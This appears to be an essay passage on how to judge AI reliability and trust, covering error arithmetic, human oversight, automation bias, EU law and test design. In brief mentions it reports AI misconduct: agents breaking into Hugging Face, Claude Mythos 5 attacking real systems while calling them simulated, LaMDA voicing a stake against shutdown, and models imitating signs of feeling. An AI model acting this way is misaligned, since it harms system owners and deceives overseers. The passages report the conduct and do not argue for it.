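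Voting doesn't always work. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested models on a puzzle in which two rows of counters have to change places. The models got most moves right, but they got a few hard ones wrong more than half the time, so extra votes only confirmed the mistake. The hard moves mostly differed between models. Working strictly one move at a time, o4-mini failed beyond 11 counters on each side, but it could solve the puzzle with 13 when the researchers had it predict several moves ahead at the points where its answers disagreed.

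A sudden collapse may not even mean that a model has stopped reasoning. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that tiny errors build up as a task gets longer, until they are large enough to change the answer. Their formula has two adjustable numbers. In one simple case it becomes:

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(*r* × *c*²))

Here *c* is the length of the task and *r* measures the noise in each step. If *r* is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100, 22% at length 200 and 6% at length 400. The model is the same at every length, although on a graph it appears to reach a sudden limit. The formula fitted three models well on most of eight tasks, but it failed completely in one example.

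The breakdown was real, and Lawsen was wrong to attribute all of it to the test. But Shojaee and colleagues concluded too much from it, because a small, steady error rate could have produced much the same result. Whether programs and votes should count depends on the purpose of the test. They matter little to someone asking whether a model reasons as people do, but a company that wants a million steps done correctly has good reason to use them.

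### Predictions that were too high and too low

Experts have both overestimated and underestimated computers at chess. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program would beat every human player unless it had general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, almost 30 years after Simon and Newell's deadline, and it could only play chess.

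More recent predictions have also been wrong. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In the Swedish screening trial reported in 2026, radiologists still read every scan. Forecasters have also underestimated AI's mathematical ability. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest to predict how well the best AI would do on a set of competition problems by the following June. Forecasters expected it to solve about 13%, but it solved 50%.

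The remark about fundamental barriers was also too pessimistic. Seventeen months later, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cited computer-checked progress that AI had helped make on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids.

People remember these predictions partly because they were wrong, so the predictions can't show whether overestimating or underestimating AI is more common. They do suggest how each error happens. Hinton had seen AI do well at reading images and underestimated the rest of a radiologist's job. Hofstadter assumed that a machine would need the same broad intelligence that people bring to chess.

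### Right once, or right every time

Optimists and pessimists can also both find good evidence for their views in the same model today. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 short questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families of four, with the same kind of task in each family and small changes in the details. Every question had stumped at least one model during development, so the results don't show how often models fail in everyday use.

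The researchers asked each model every question six times. From the results they calculated how often it would be right on a single try, how often it would be right at least once in 16 tries at a family (four at each question), and how often it would be right on all 16:

| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in 16 | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
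| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 98.5% | 25.6% |

The five best models scored 96 to 98% on single tries, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right every time.

If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes had been scattered at random, it would have got all 16 right only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It did better because most of its mistakes were on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions they never got right and half from questions they sometimes got right.

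Someone who tries a few of these questions on a leading model will probably see only correct answers. But if a million people ask one question each, a model that is right 97.8% of the time will give 22,000 of them a wrong answer, and the silliest mistakes will spread online. Kelly and colleagues began by collecting failures that people had shared on social media. Satisfied users and people who post mistakes are both right about what they saw.

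The figure that matters depends on the job. A mathematician who can check every proof may need a model to be right only once in 16 tries, but a pharmacy that wants a model to read 16 labels with nobody checking needs it to be right every time.

A surprising mistake is also weak evidence of a missing ability, because when one of the better models failed in a family, it usually failed on just one of the four questions and answered the other three correctly every time. Two people could also disagree about the same model because one of them is using a faster setting. When Kelly and colleagues reduced how much reasoning Gemini 4 Carbon did, its score for getting all 16 right on mathematical and rule-following questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its score on questions about images barely changed.

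A single person answered the first question in each family correctly 90.8% of the time. This figure isn't fairly comparable with the models' scores, because the researchers removed questions that too many people got wrong and chose ones that models got wrong. They also didn't ask anyone the same question twice, so nobody knows how people would do if they had to be right 16 times.

People and models tended to find different kinds of question hard. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the tasks the models did worst, though people found them easy. Across 19 kinds of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite patterns.

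The same person can both overestimate and underestimate a model's judgement, partly because most people judge how hard a task is by how hard they would find it themselves. When a model solves a logic puzzle, they are too impressed and expect it to manage something as simple as counting the keys on a ring. If they see it miscount the keys first, they may not trust it with the logic puzzle, which it would probably have solved.

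## When is it reasonable to let an AI system decide?

Before a pharmacy lets a model read its labels unchecked, it needs to know how often the model is right, what a misread label would do to a patient, whether anyone could correct the mistake in time, and who would be responsible for the harm. Some of these questions have numerical answers, but a more accurate model would not settle the ones about what people owe one another.

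### Reliance and trust

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will perform. Many philosophical accounts hold that trust involves more. For Annette Baier, trusting someone means relying on that person's goodwill. Her 1986 essay "Trust and Antitrust" uses the example of Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them, but he wouldn't have betrayed their trust, because they were only relying on his habits.

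Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, uses this distinction to argue that nobody can genuinely trust an AI system. He compares three accounts of trust:

| Account | What the person who trusts expects | Ryan's view of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | The other party will perform, whatever its motive | AI can meet this, but it is only reliance |
| Affective | The other party will act out of goodwill, moved by the fact that someone is counting on it | AI can't meet this, because it feels nothing |
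| Normative | The other party will do what it ought to do, and deserves blame if it doesn't | AI can't meet this, because it can't bear responsibility |

*Limits of Trust in Medical AI* reaches the same conclusion about medicine, where AI systems can be reliable but not trustworthy.

Some philosophers defend trust in AI. Mark Coeckelbergh argues that machines can appear to people as social partners, which allows a kind of "quasi-trust" even if they lack the capacities that full trust requires. Ryan replies that this trust is misplaced, misleads people about what AI can do, and draws attention away from the companies behind it. Jeff Buechner and Herman Tavani argue that people often trust whole networks. For example, a buyer on eBay deals with staff, other users and software without knowing which of them does what. Ryan answers that the buyer trusts the company and only relies on its software.

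One of Tavani's own examples seems to support Ryan. Tavani imagines that his wife urgently needs to get to hospital, but his robot driver refuses to go through a red light. He would feel let down, but he admits it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betraying him.

Much of this dispute is about the word "trust", since someone who uses it in the rational sense could accept everything Ryan believes about what AI systems can do. But the distinction between trust and reliance is useful in practice, because a hospital that merely relies on a system still has to work out which people owe the patient an explanation when the system fails.

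### Is a good record enough?

People can rely on a system that has no purposes, as they rely on lifts and as a urologist can rely on a risk formula. They need a record of good performance and a reason to expect it to continue.

An example that Ryan takes from the philosopher Nancy Potter shows why the second part matters. A sexist employer treats the women on his staff well, but only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him for as long as the law is enforced. To predict what will happen if the law changes, someone would need to know his motive as well as his record.

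Knowing a system's goals would help us judge whether its past performance will continue, but there are other reasons to expect that it will. A formula that scores one disease will mostly be used on cases like those in its record, so a hospital can learn a lot from past results. An AI agent with access to the hospital's email will often encounter situations that nobody has tested. The developer may also replace the model with a new version that has no record.

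### Fewer mistakes, bigger losses

Even a long record can mislead if it counts mistakes without weighing them. Suppose a person in a hospital office sorts letters that refer patients to specialists. She puts 8% of them in the wrong queue, and each mistake costs 1 unit, such as a wasted appointment. An AI system gets only 4% wrong. But one in 20 of its mistakes is of a kind she never makes, such as closing an urgent referral, and costs 50 units. The expected loss per letter is the error rate multiplied by the average cost of an error:

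- person: 0.08 × 1 = 0.08
- system: 0.04 × (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 50) = 0.138

The system makes half as many mistakes but does over 70% more damage, so it is the worse choice.

This result depends on how bad the rare mistake is and on the assumption that the person never loses a referral. The system would be better if a lost referral counted for less than 21 units, or if more than about one in 68 of the person's mistakes were as serious as a lost referral. The hospital therefore has to examine the person's worst mistakes as carefully as the machine's.

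A trial can also miss rare disasters. This system loses one referral in every 500 letters, so a trial of 1,000 letters has roughly a one-in-seven chance of including no lost referrals. In that case, the system would look about twice as good as the person. If its rate of ordinary mistakes stayed the same, the hospital would need to see about 3,600 letters in a row without a lost referral to be 95% confident that the system was the better choice.

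### Undoing mistakes and passing on hard cases

The hospital doesn't have to choose between the person and the system as they stand. It could make mistakes easier to undo, for example by telling each patient's own doctor what the system decided and allowing a week for objections. Or it could have the system pass the 1,000 letters it is least sure about to the person, who still gets 8% of them wrong. These are the results for 10,000 letters:

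| Arrangement | Ordinary mistakes | Lost referrals | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person sorts every letter | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| System sorts every letter | 380 | 20 | 1,380 |
| System sorts every letter, but objections cut the cost of a lost referral to 5 | 380 | 20 | 480 |
| System passes on 1,000 letters, which include three-quarters of both kinds of mistake | 175 | 5 | 425 |
| System passes on 1,000 letters, which include three-quarters of its ordinary mistakes but only a tenth of its lost referrals | 175 | 18 | 1,075 |

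The last two rows differ only in whether the system has low confidence when it is about to lose a referral. If it makes its worst mistakes with high confidence, passing on the doubtful letters still leaves the hospital worse off than before it bought the system. An average measure of calibration could miss this, because lost referrals are a small share of the letters.

The right amount of caution depends on the stakes. A system should pass a case to a person when:

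(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the probability that the system is right, *L* is the loss from a mistake, and *c* is the loss from asking a person, including her time and her own mistakes. If *c* is 0.1 and *L* is 1, the system should decide alone only when it is more than 90% sure. If *L* is 50, it should be more than 99.8% sure. A badly calibrated system that reports 99.8% but is right only 95% of the time will keep many letters that it should pass on.

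Language models don't always act on the confidence they report, so the hospital shouldn't leave this step to the model. Ordinary software can compare the reported confidence with the threshold and send the letter to a person if the confidence is too low.

### Does adding a person help?

Many organisations prefer to have a person review every decision. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks, while results were better in creative tasks such as writing.

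The benefit of combining people and AI also depended on which was more accurate alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time and AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and AI 73%, but together they were right only 69% of the time. One explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to ignore the AI.

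Simple arithmetic shows how hard it is to improve on a good system. Suppose a reviewer catches a share *d* of the system's mistakes but wrongly overrules a share *f* of its correct decisions. If the system's error rate is *e*, the reviewer reduces the number of mistakes only if:

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

If an AI system makes the wrong decision 4% of the time, a reviewer who catches half of the mistakes reduces the total number of errors only by wrongly overruling fewer than about one in 48 correct decisions. If the system's error rate falls to 1%, the limit is about one in 200.

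But the number of mistakes is the wrong measure when some are much worse than others. If the reviewer in the hospital office catches ten of the 20 lost referrals, she saves 500 units, which would make up for almost 500 new ordinary mistakes. The pooled result is therefore a poor reason to remove reviewers who mainly guard against disasters. The experiments also date from 2020 to 2023, so most of the systems were much weaker than today's.

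How people and machines divide the work may matter too. The doctors who consulted GPT-4 did no better than GPT-4 alone, but in the Swedish screening trial, using software to choose which scans needed a second radiologist reduced radiologists' work without making screening worse.

Reviewers also tend to agree with the machine. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, discuss this tendency to rely too much on AI outputs, which researchers call automation bias. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong:

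| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Part of each gap may exist because the correct suggestions helped. But even the most experienced group were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong, and reviewers are there to catch such errors. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economist Johannes Walter complained that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea".

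A hospital can test whether its reviewers are really checking by slipping letters with known mistakes into the queue and counting how many they catch. Someone would need to remove those letters before they affect a patient.

### Decisions that someone must answer for

Some people think a human should make certain decisions even if a machine would be more accurate. Posner wants a person to settle close legal cases. One reason he gave, in a lecture described by the University of Chicago Law School, is that judges belong to an institution that would be difficult to reproduce artificially. They answer to higher courts, deal with other jurisdictions and respond to political and social pressure.

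Afrouzi goes further in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, rejecting AI judges even if they always reach the same result as a good human judge. Afrouzi imagines a "syntax monster" that predicts word for word what a judge would write by studying patterns in earlier texts. Suppose it orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The true answer is that certain words tend to appear near certain others. That explains where the ruling came from, but it isn't the kind of thing that could justify taking Tom's money. Afrouzi thinks AI judges would have the same defect, because they too would base their decisions on correlations.

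This objection applies only to decisions that need this kind of justification. Afrouzi accepts that the monster could replace an economist who forecasts markets, since the economist's forecasts also rest on causes and correlations. The objection should not apply to software that looks for tumours either.

The law professor Eugene Volokh, by contrast, sees little reason to prefer a human judge in the great majority of cases if an AI judge can write legal arguments as persuasive as a good judge's. In his view, the AI need not explain how it reached its decision, as long as it gives good reasons for it. Afrouzi replies that the decision does not rest on reasons added afterwards. Some cases may also have no right answer until a legal process produces one, so people must be able to defend the process in advance.

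The point about process is strongest in close cases, which may have no correct answer for a more accurate system to match. The claim about what AI decisions rest on is less secure. A human judge's ruling also results from brain cells firing, yet it can still rest on legal reasons. Whether a model's verdict depends on the legal arguments it considers is partly an empirical question, and the evidence on models' written reasoning is mixed. Afrouzi acknowledges that a human judge's stated reasons may not be the real ones either, but argues that we know this of an AI judge and can only suspect it of a human one.

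Another reply is that the decider doesn't have to be accountable if an institution is. Andreas Matthias has argued that it would be unfair to blame anyone for what a learning machine does, because nobody fully controls it. Ryan disagrees, and thinks it would be absurd for a manufacturer to escape responsibility for a crash caused by a fault in a self-driving car's software on the grounds that the car made its own decisions. He accepts that holding manufacturers responsible may make them more cautious, and thinks they should be.

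Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, would also put more of the burden on institutions. He proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm, test whether human oversight of it works, and give the public a say before going ahead. This seems better than blaming a reviewer for errors she had little chance of catching.

Holding institutions responsible works well when money can repair the harm, but less well for a defendant whom a court wrongly keeps in jail, because compensation won't give him back the time. He needs someone who will hear his objection now and can release him. That person doesn't have to make the first decision, so a right of appeal to a human judge might be enough if the judge has time to consider the case afresh.

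Consent also matters. The American Arbitration Association has developed an AI system for settling private disputes, and such systems could be much cheaper and faster than the usual process. Two companies that disagree about a late delivery can choose to accept an AI's ruling to save time and money, but a defendant in a criminal court has no such choice.

### What European law requires

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, already restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. As AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) explains, Article 22 is a general ban on such decisions, with exceptions such as when the person explicitly consents or a contract makes the decision necessary. The ban covers decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing someone a loan.

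In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen this rule. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, Article 22 would list the conditions that permit automated decisions instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports, however, that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop this change. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on the wider package. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* notes that negotiations on a final text can't begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own position. The existing rule therefore still applies.

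A separate law, the AI Act, covers systems it classes as high-risk, including many used for hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them during use. The overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with a few exceptions.

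The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It also softened the duty to train staff. Organisations must take steps to improve their employees' understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

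Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the AI Act puts too much responsibility for automation bias on developers, when the work setting also contributes to it. A developer can warn a reviewer not to accept the system's answers too readily, but this will do little good if the hospital gives her 20 seconds to check each letter.

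## What evidence would settle the dispute?

Before collecting evidence, it helps to work out which disagreements are about facts. A hospital can test whether its reviewers catch mistakes by planting some and counting how many they find. This kind of test can't settle whether an AI agent "really" has purposes, because people who argue about it often mean different things by "purpose".

### Facts and words

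In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers retells a story from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means passing in front of it, beside it and behind it. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel went, so distinguishing the two meanings settles the dispute.

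Chalmers suggests banning the disputed word and checking whether the two sides still disagree about anything. If people define the word differently, each definition gets its own label. "Purpose" needs at least four:

| Label | Definition | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose 1 | The system chooses and adjusts its actions to bring about an outcome | Tests of goal pursuit |
| Purpose 2 | The outcome helps a living thing keep itself going | How the system gets its parts and energy |
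| Purpose 3 | The system feels something about whether it succeeds | No agreed test |
| Purpose 4 | The system formed the goal itself | Where the goal came from |

Jaeger and an interpretationist could agree that today's agents have some of purpose 1 and none of purpose 2. If they still argued about whether agents have "real" purposes, they would probably be arguing about the word. There is a fact about whether an agent has feelings, even if nobody knows how to find it out, but whether a purpose requires feelings depends on how "purpose" is defined.

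Whether a model has goals of its own (purpose 4) is partly a question of fact. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then do the ones they chose. The models avoided tedious work and preferred tasks whose ideal answers resembled their own free writing. The researchers conclude that training objectives don't explain many of these preferences. This is evidence against the view that developers chose every goal a model has. But a sceptic who counts anything absorbed from human text as borrowed can accept the result and still deny that the goals are the model's own, because that disagreement is about what "its own" means.

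Disputes about words can still matter. Chalmers gives the example of law, where the meaning of "murder" seriously affects people's lives. If a court had to decide whether an AI agent "intended" to mislead a customer, the definition could determine who pays.

Some definitions also come with predictions. For example, a sceptic who thinks only living things have purposes may expect a system with nothing at stake to act foolishly in strange situations. Many experiments could test that prediction, though none can test the definition itself.

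### Predictions made in advance

According to *Machine Psychology* (2023), a good experiment starts from a hypothesis: if the system has a certain ability, it should do one thing, and if it lacks the ability, it should do another. A result favours one side only if the two sides expected different things. Bayes' theorem shows by how much:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the defender is right / chance of the result if the sceptic is right)

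Suppose an observer thinks the defender and the sceptic are equally likely to be right, and then an agent gets round an obstacle unlike any it has met. If the defender had put the chance of this at 80% and the sceptic had put it at 20%, the odds move to 4 to 1 in the defender's favour. If both had put it at 80%, the odds don't move, however clever the agent looked. Both sides need to write down their predictions before the test, because either could easily claim afterwards to have expected the result.

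For the four main factual disputes, the predictions might look like this:

| Dispute | Test | A sceptic should predict | A defender should predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | New decisions, each in many equivalent wordings | Choices that were consistent on familiar problems become inconsistent on new ones | Choices on new problems are at least as consistent as those of careful people |
| Goal pursuit | Unfamiliar settings with obstacles, useless distractions and changes of goal | The agent repeats familiar steps or gives up | The agent finds another route, ignores the distractions and changes course when its goal changes |
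| Accuracy | Real cases whose outcomes nobody knows yet, including unusual ones | The system falls behind professionals on the unusual cases | The system matches professionals on those cases too |
| Severity of errors | The total harm from all mistakes over thousands of cases | Rare disasters make the system more harmful than people | The system does less harm even when disasters are included |

A correct prediction by either side counts against the other. So far, the results are mixed. On coherence, strong models gave answers that fitted a single belief across 16 prompts, which counts against the sceptic. Jev solved a textbook problem but failed an edited version with the same logic, which counts against the defender. On goal pursuit, the agents that broke into Hugging Face found routes nobody had listed, but the agent in the grid world kept collecting a useless key. AI forecasters have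 tied with professionals. The evidence on severity is the weakest, because most experiments count mistakes without measuring the harm they do.

Evidence that AI models choose coherently would not show that they have the same preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes models whose investment choices were rarely circular, yet the researchers' estimates of the models' preferences differed by nearly a factor of four between model families. Two coherent models could therefore give the same saver very different advice.

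Some sceptics will decline to make any of these predictions. As Smolin and Wilder acknowledge, such sceptics can deny that models have beliefs whatever the results. Their position is consistent, but it is no longer a reason to expect bad decisions from models.

### What a good test needs

The test problems should be unfamiliar to the system. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal, recommends keeping test questions private and having an independent third party check both the questions and the results. Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their 544 questions for a similar reason. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to spot unfair questions. As a compromise, *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) suggests that companies disclose how they built and checked the tests they use to satisfy regulators, without necessarily publishing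 the questions still in use.

Researchers should also ask each question several times and in several equivalent wordings. Suppose a model answers a question six times and gets five right. Its accuracy on a single try is 83%. To estimate how often it would be right several times in a row, Kelly and colleagues use this formula:

chance that all *k* answers are right = *c*/*n* × (*c* − 1)/(*n* − 1) × … , with *k* terms

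Here *n* is the number of tries and *c* is the number of correct answers. If *n* is 6 and *c* is 5, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right is 5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3, or one in three. The chance that at least one of the four is right is 100%, because only one of the six is wrong. If the model also got five out of six on each of three rewordings, the chance of getting all 16 answers right would be (1/3)⁴, or about 1%. A defender could therefore quote 100% and a sceptic 1% from the same 24 answers.

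People and machines should be tested under the same conditions. *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* (2024) describes an experiment in which people received examples, instructions and feedback before the test, while the language model GPT-2 received none. When language models received comparable help in a later study, they did better than people even in the hardest conditions. The mismatch is easy to overlook because psychologists routinely give people practice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions practice trials and attention checks as help that people often get and models don't.

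One solution is to generate both versions of an experiment from the same file. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 258 experiments on common sense and compared 50 models with people. On the text experiments, agreement between one half of the human participants and the other half was 0.93, where 1 is perfect, while the best model's agreement with people was 0.59. The 0.93 is a useful ceiling, since a model shouldn't be expected to match people more closely than they match one another. However, the 0.59 measures how closely the model's answers resemble people's, not how rational they are. Many of the questions had no correct answer, and where there was one, a model could have differed from people by being right more often.

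The human data in these comparisons are often poor. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) lists common faults, including small samples of people who were easy to recruit, different questions for people and models, and no estimate of uncertainty. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities, developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and how their test differed from the model's. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education and reporting the percentage the system outperforms. That is a sensible standard for general abilities, but a hospital needs a comparison with its own radiologists.

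The conditions that should be the same for AI and people depend on the question being asked. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that human-like answers are poor evidence of human-like thought unless the model works under human-like constraints, such as limited memory. It scores Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, at about 0.96 for matching human performance but gives it a low score for the plausibility of its structure. This matters to someone asking whether AI thinks as people do, but a hospital has no reason to limit its software's memory. When it compares the software with doctors, it should let both use whatever tools they would have at work.

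*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) argues that psychologists calibrated intelligence and personality tests on people, so a model's score may not measure the same trait. This is a good reason to distrust a chatbot's IQ score. It is a weaker objection to counting how many referral letters a person and a model each put in the wrong queue, because a misplaced letter does the same harm whether a person or a model misplaced it.

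To learn whether an internal signal guides an agent's behaviour, researchers have to change it. A strong test would go like this:

1. Find the signal that seems to represent the agent's goal.
2. Write down where the agent should go if the signal pointed somewhere else.
3. Change only that signal, and watch where the agent goes.
4. Make an equally large random change as a comparison.

If the agent travels competently to the new place, and the random change has no such effect, the signal probably represents a goal that the agent acts on. If nothing happens, the researchers may have decoded information that the agent doesn't use. The experiments on Othello and rhyming came close to this design, but changing a single layer of the grid agent's activity had little effect.

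Finally, researchers need to track real outcomes. The best design assigns cases at random to a person or a system and follows all of them long enough to count rare harms. Random assignment also avoids the selective labels problem that complicates studies of bail. Researchers should measure the outcome people ultimately care about. In the Nairobi clinics, reviewers found fewer errors with AI, but patients were no more likely to report feeling better.

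### The gaming problem

Behaviour is good evidence of feelings in animals but weak evidence in AI, as the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch explain in an essay on York University's news site, YFile (2023). Their example is LaMDA, a Google language model, which wrote that being turned off "would be exactly like death for me". Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had been talking to it, came to believe that it could feel.

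Scientists who study pain in animals look for markers such as nursing a wound, or giving up something valuable to avoid a harmful stimulus, but only once the stimulus becomes severe enough. Unlike an octopus, a language model can learn from human writing which markers people find convincing, because its training text is full of descriptions of feelings and arguments about what would prove them. A system without feelings can therefore use human data to mimic the behaviour that persuades people it has them, which Andrews and Birch call the gaming problem.

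Gaming doesn't require an intention to deceive. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that shows pained facial expressions when a trainee doctor presses on it. The expressions are a programmed response to pressure, and nobody thinks the robot suffers.

Gaming makes a marker weaker evidence of pain, and Bayes' theorem lets us calculate how much weaker. Suppose a creature in pain would show a marker 90% of the time. If a creature without pain would show it only 5% of the time, seeing the marker multiplies the odds of pain by 18. But if a system without pain would show it 85% of the time, because it learned to do so from human text, seeing the marker multiplies the odds by only 1.06.

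Looking for more markers of sentience would only partly solve the problem. Birch (2024), in *Testing for Sentience in AI*, explains that the method works in animals because an animal is much more likely to show a varied set of markers if it is sentient than if it isn't. An AI system could produce the whole set by drawing on knowledge of what people find persuasive, whether or not it is sentient. Ethics Blog (2025) still recommends combining as many kinds of indicator as possible, including ones about a system's structure. This is reasonable, but a single indicator that imitation couldn't explain would be stronger evidence than many that it could.

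Andrews and Birch therefore want markers below the level of behaviour, such as the kinds of computation a system performs. They admit that current theories of consciousness can't supply these markers, because the theories rest on human evidence, which doesn't distinguish the essential features of the human brain from the accidental ones. They propose looking for features shared by animals whose sentience may have evolved separately, such as octopuses, crabs and mammals. That could take decades, so purpose 3 is likely to stay unresolved for a long time.

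The same problem weakens some evidence about purposes, such as an agent's fluent objections to its instructions. This kind of gaming does little to weaken evidence about accuracy, because sounding like a good forecaster does not help a system predict next month's events.

### One expert against an average

Even careful researchers can choose the wrong human benchmark. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 mark business decisions that another model had written. To check the marks, they asked 16 practising managers to rate ten of the cases from 1 to 5 on four qualities, such as how well the decision was justified. Claude's ratings correlated at .715 with the managers' average, while the correlation between one manager and another averaged only .158. The researchers concluded that Claude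 agreed with the group's opinion more consistently than any single expert agreed with another.

The two figures are not comparable, because an average is less noisy than a single rating. A manager, too, would agree better with an average than with one colleague, so the fairer benchmark is how well one manager agrees with the average of the other 15.

If every pair of managers has the same correlation *r*, and their ratings are equally spread out, one manager's expected correlation with the average of *k* others is:

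*r*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If each manager's ratings are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, one manager's covariance with the average is *r*, and the average has a standard deviation of √((1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*). Dividing the covariance by that standard deviation gives the formula. With *r* = .158 and *k* = 15, the result is .612/1.792, or about .34.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
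| One manager with another | .158 |
| One manager with the average of the other 15 (estimated) | .34 |
| Claude with the average of all 16 | .715 |

Claude still comes out ahead, but its correlation is about twice the human benchmark instead of four and a half times.

The formula's main assumption is only roughly true here, because some pairs of managers agreed far more than others. The closest pair had a correlation of .88, which is higher than Claude's .715 and contradicts the claim about "any single expert". Ozturk Birim and colleagues could avoid the assumption by leaving out one manager at a time, then comparing both that manager and Claude with the average of the other 15.

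The study is also limited by its small sample of ten cases. The managers gave nearly everything high marks, averaging 4.58 compared with Claude's 3.53. When most marks are 4s and 5s, small differences in taste can change the ranking and reduce the correlation between managers. Claude's mark was more than one point away from the managers' average 42.5% of the time. The most important limit is that the study measured agreement with managers rather than good judgement. The cases were invented, so nobody could see whether the decisions would have worked.

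### When the models keep changing

A well-designed study of AI models can be out of date before anyone reads it. Of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested, 16 came out after they had finished collecting their questions and human answers. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had helped them select questions, was no longer available by the time of the tests, and requests for it went to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A researcher who didn't notice the switch could publish results under the wrong model's name.

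*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a simple precaution of naming the dated version of each model and publishing the exact prompts. *The Benchmark Ceiling* recommends disclosing when a test was last substantially updated, whether models already score near the maximum, and whether anyone has checked that the questions were absent from their training data.

Wu and colleagues designed CogGym so that researchers can repeat the same experiments on new models and new people. Their results so far suggest that some findings go out of date faster than others. Newer and larger models resembled people more closely on common-sense questions, but the resemblance grew much more slowly than the models' scores in mathematics and coding.

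An organisation also has to decide how much an old record counts after an update. Suppose a hospital's system put 20 of 1,000 letters in the wrong queue, and a new version has got 10 of its first 200 wrong. Adding the records together gives an error rate of 2.5%, while ignoring the old one gives 5%. A compromise is to count each old letter as a fraction *w* of a new one:

error rate = (*w* × old errors + new errors) / (*w* × old letters + new letters)

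If *w* is 0.1, the estimate is 12/300, or 4%. The hospital could choose *w* by checking how much previous updates changed the error rate. If they barely changed it, the old record deserves more weight. For rare disasters, setting *w* to zero and testing again would be safer, because one new kind of mistake could outweigh a long clean record.

A single clear success refutes the claim that no machine can do something, while a failure shows only that one model failed under certain conditions. Developers can still use failures to test later models. For example, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while describing them as simulated. Developers can now check every new model for that mistake, even if its predecessor passed, because a change in training could bring it back.
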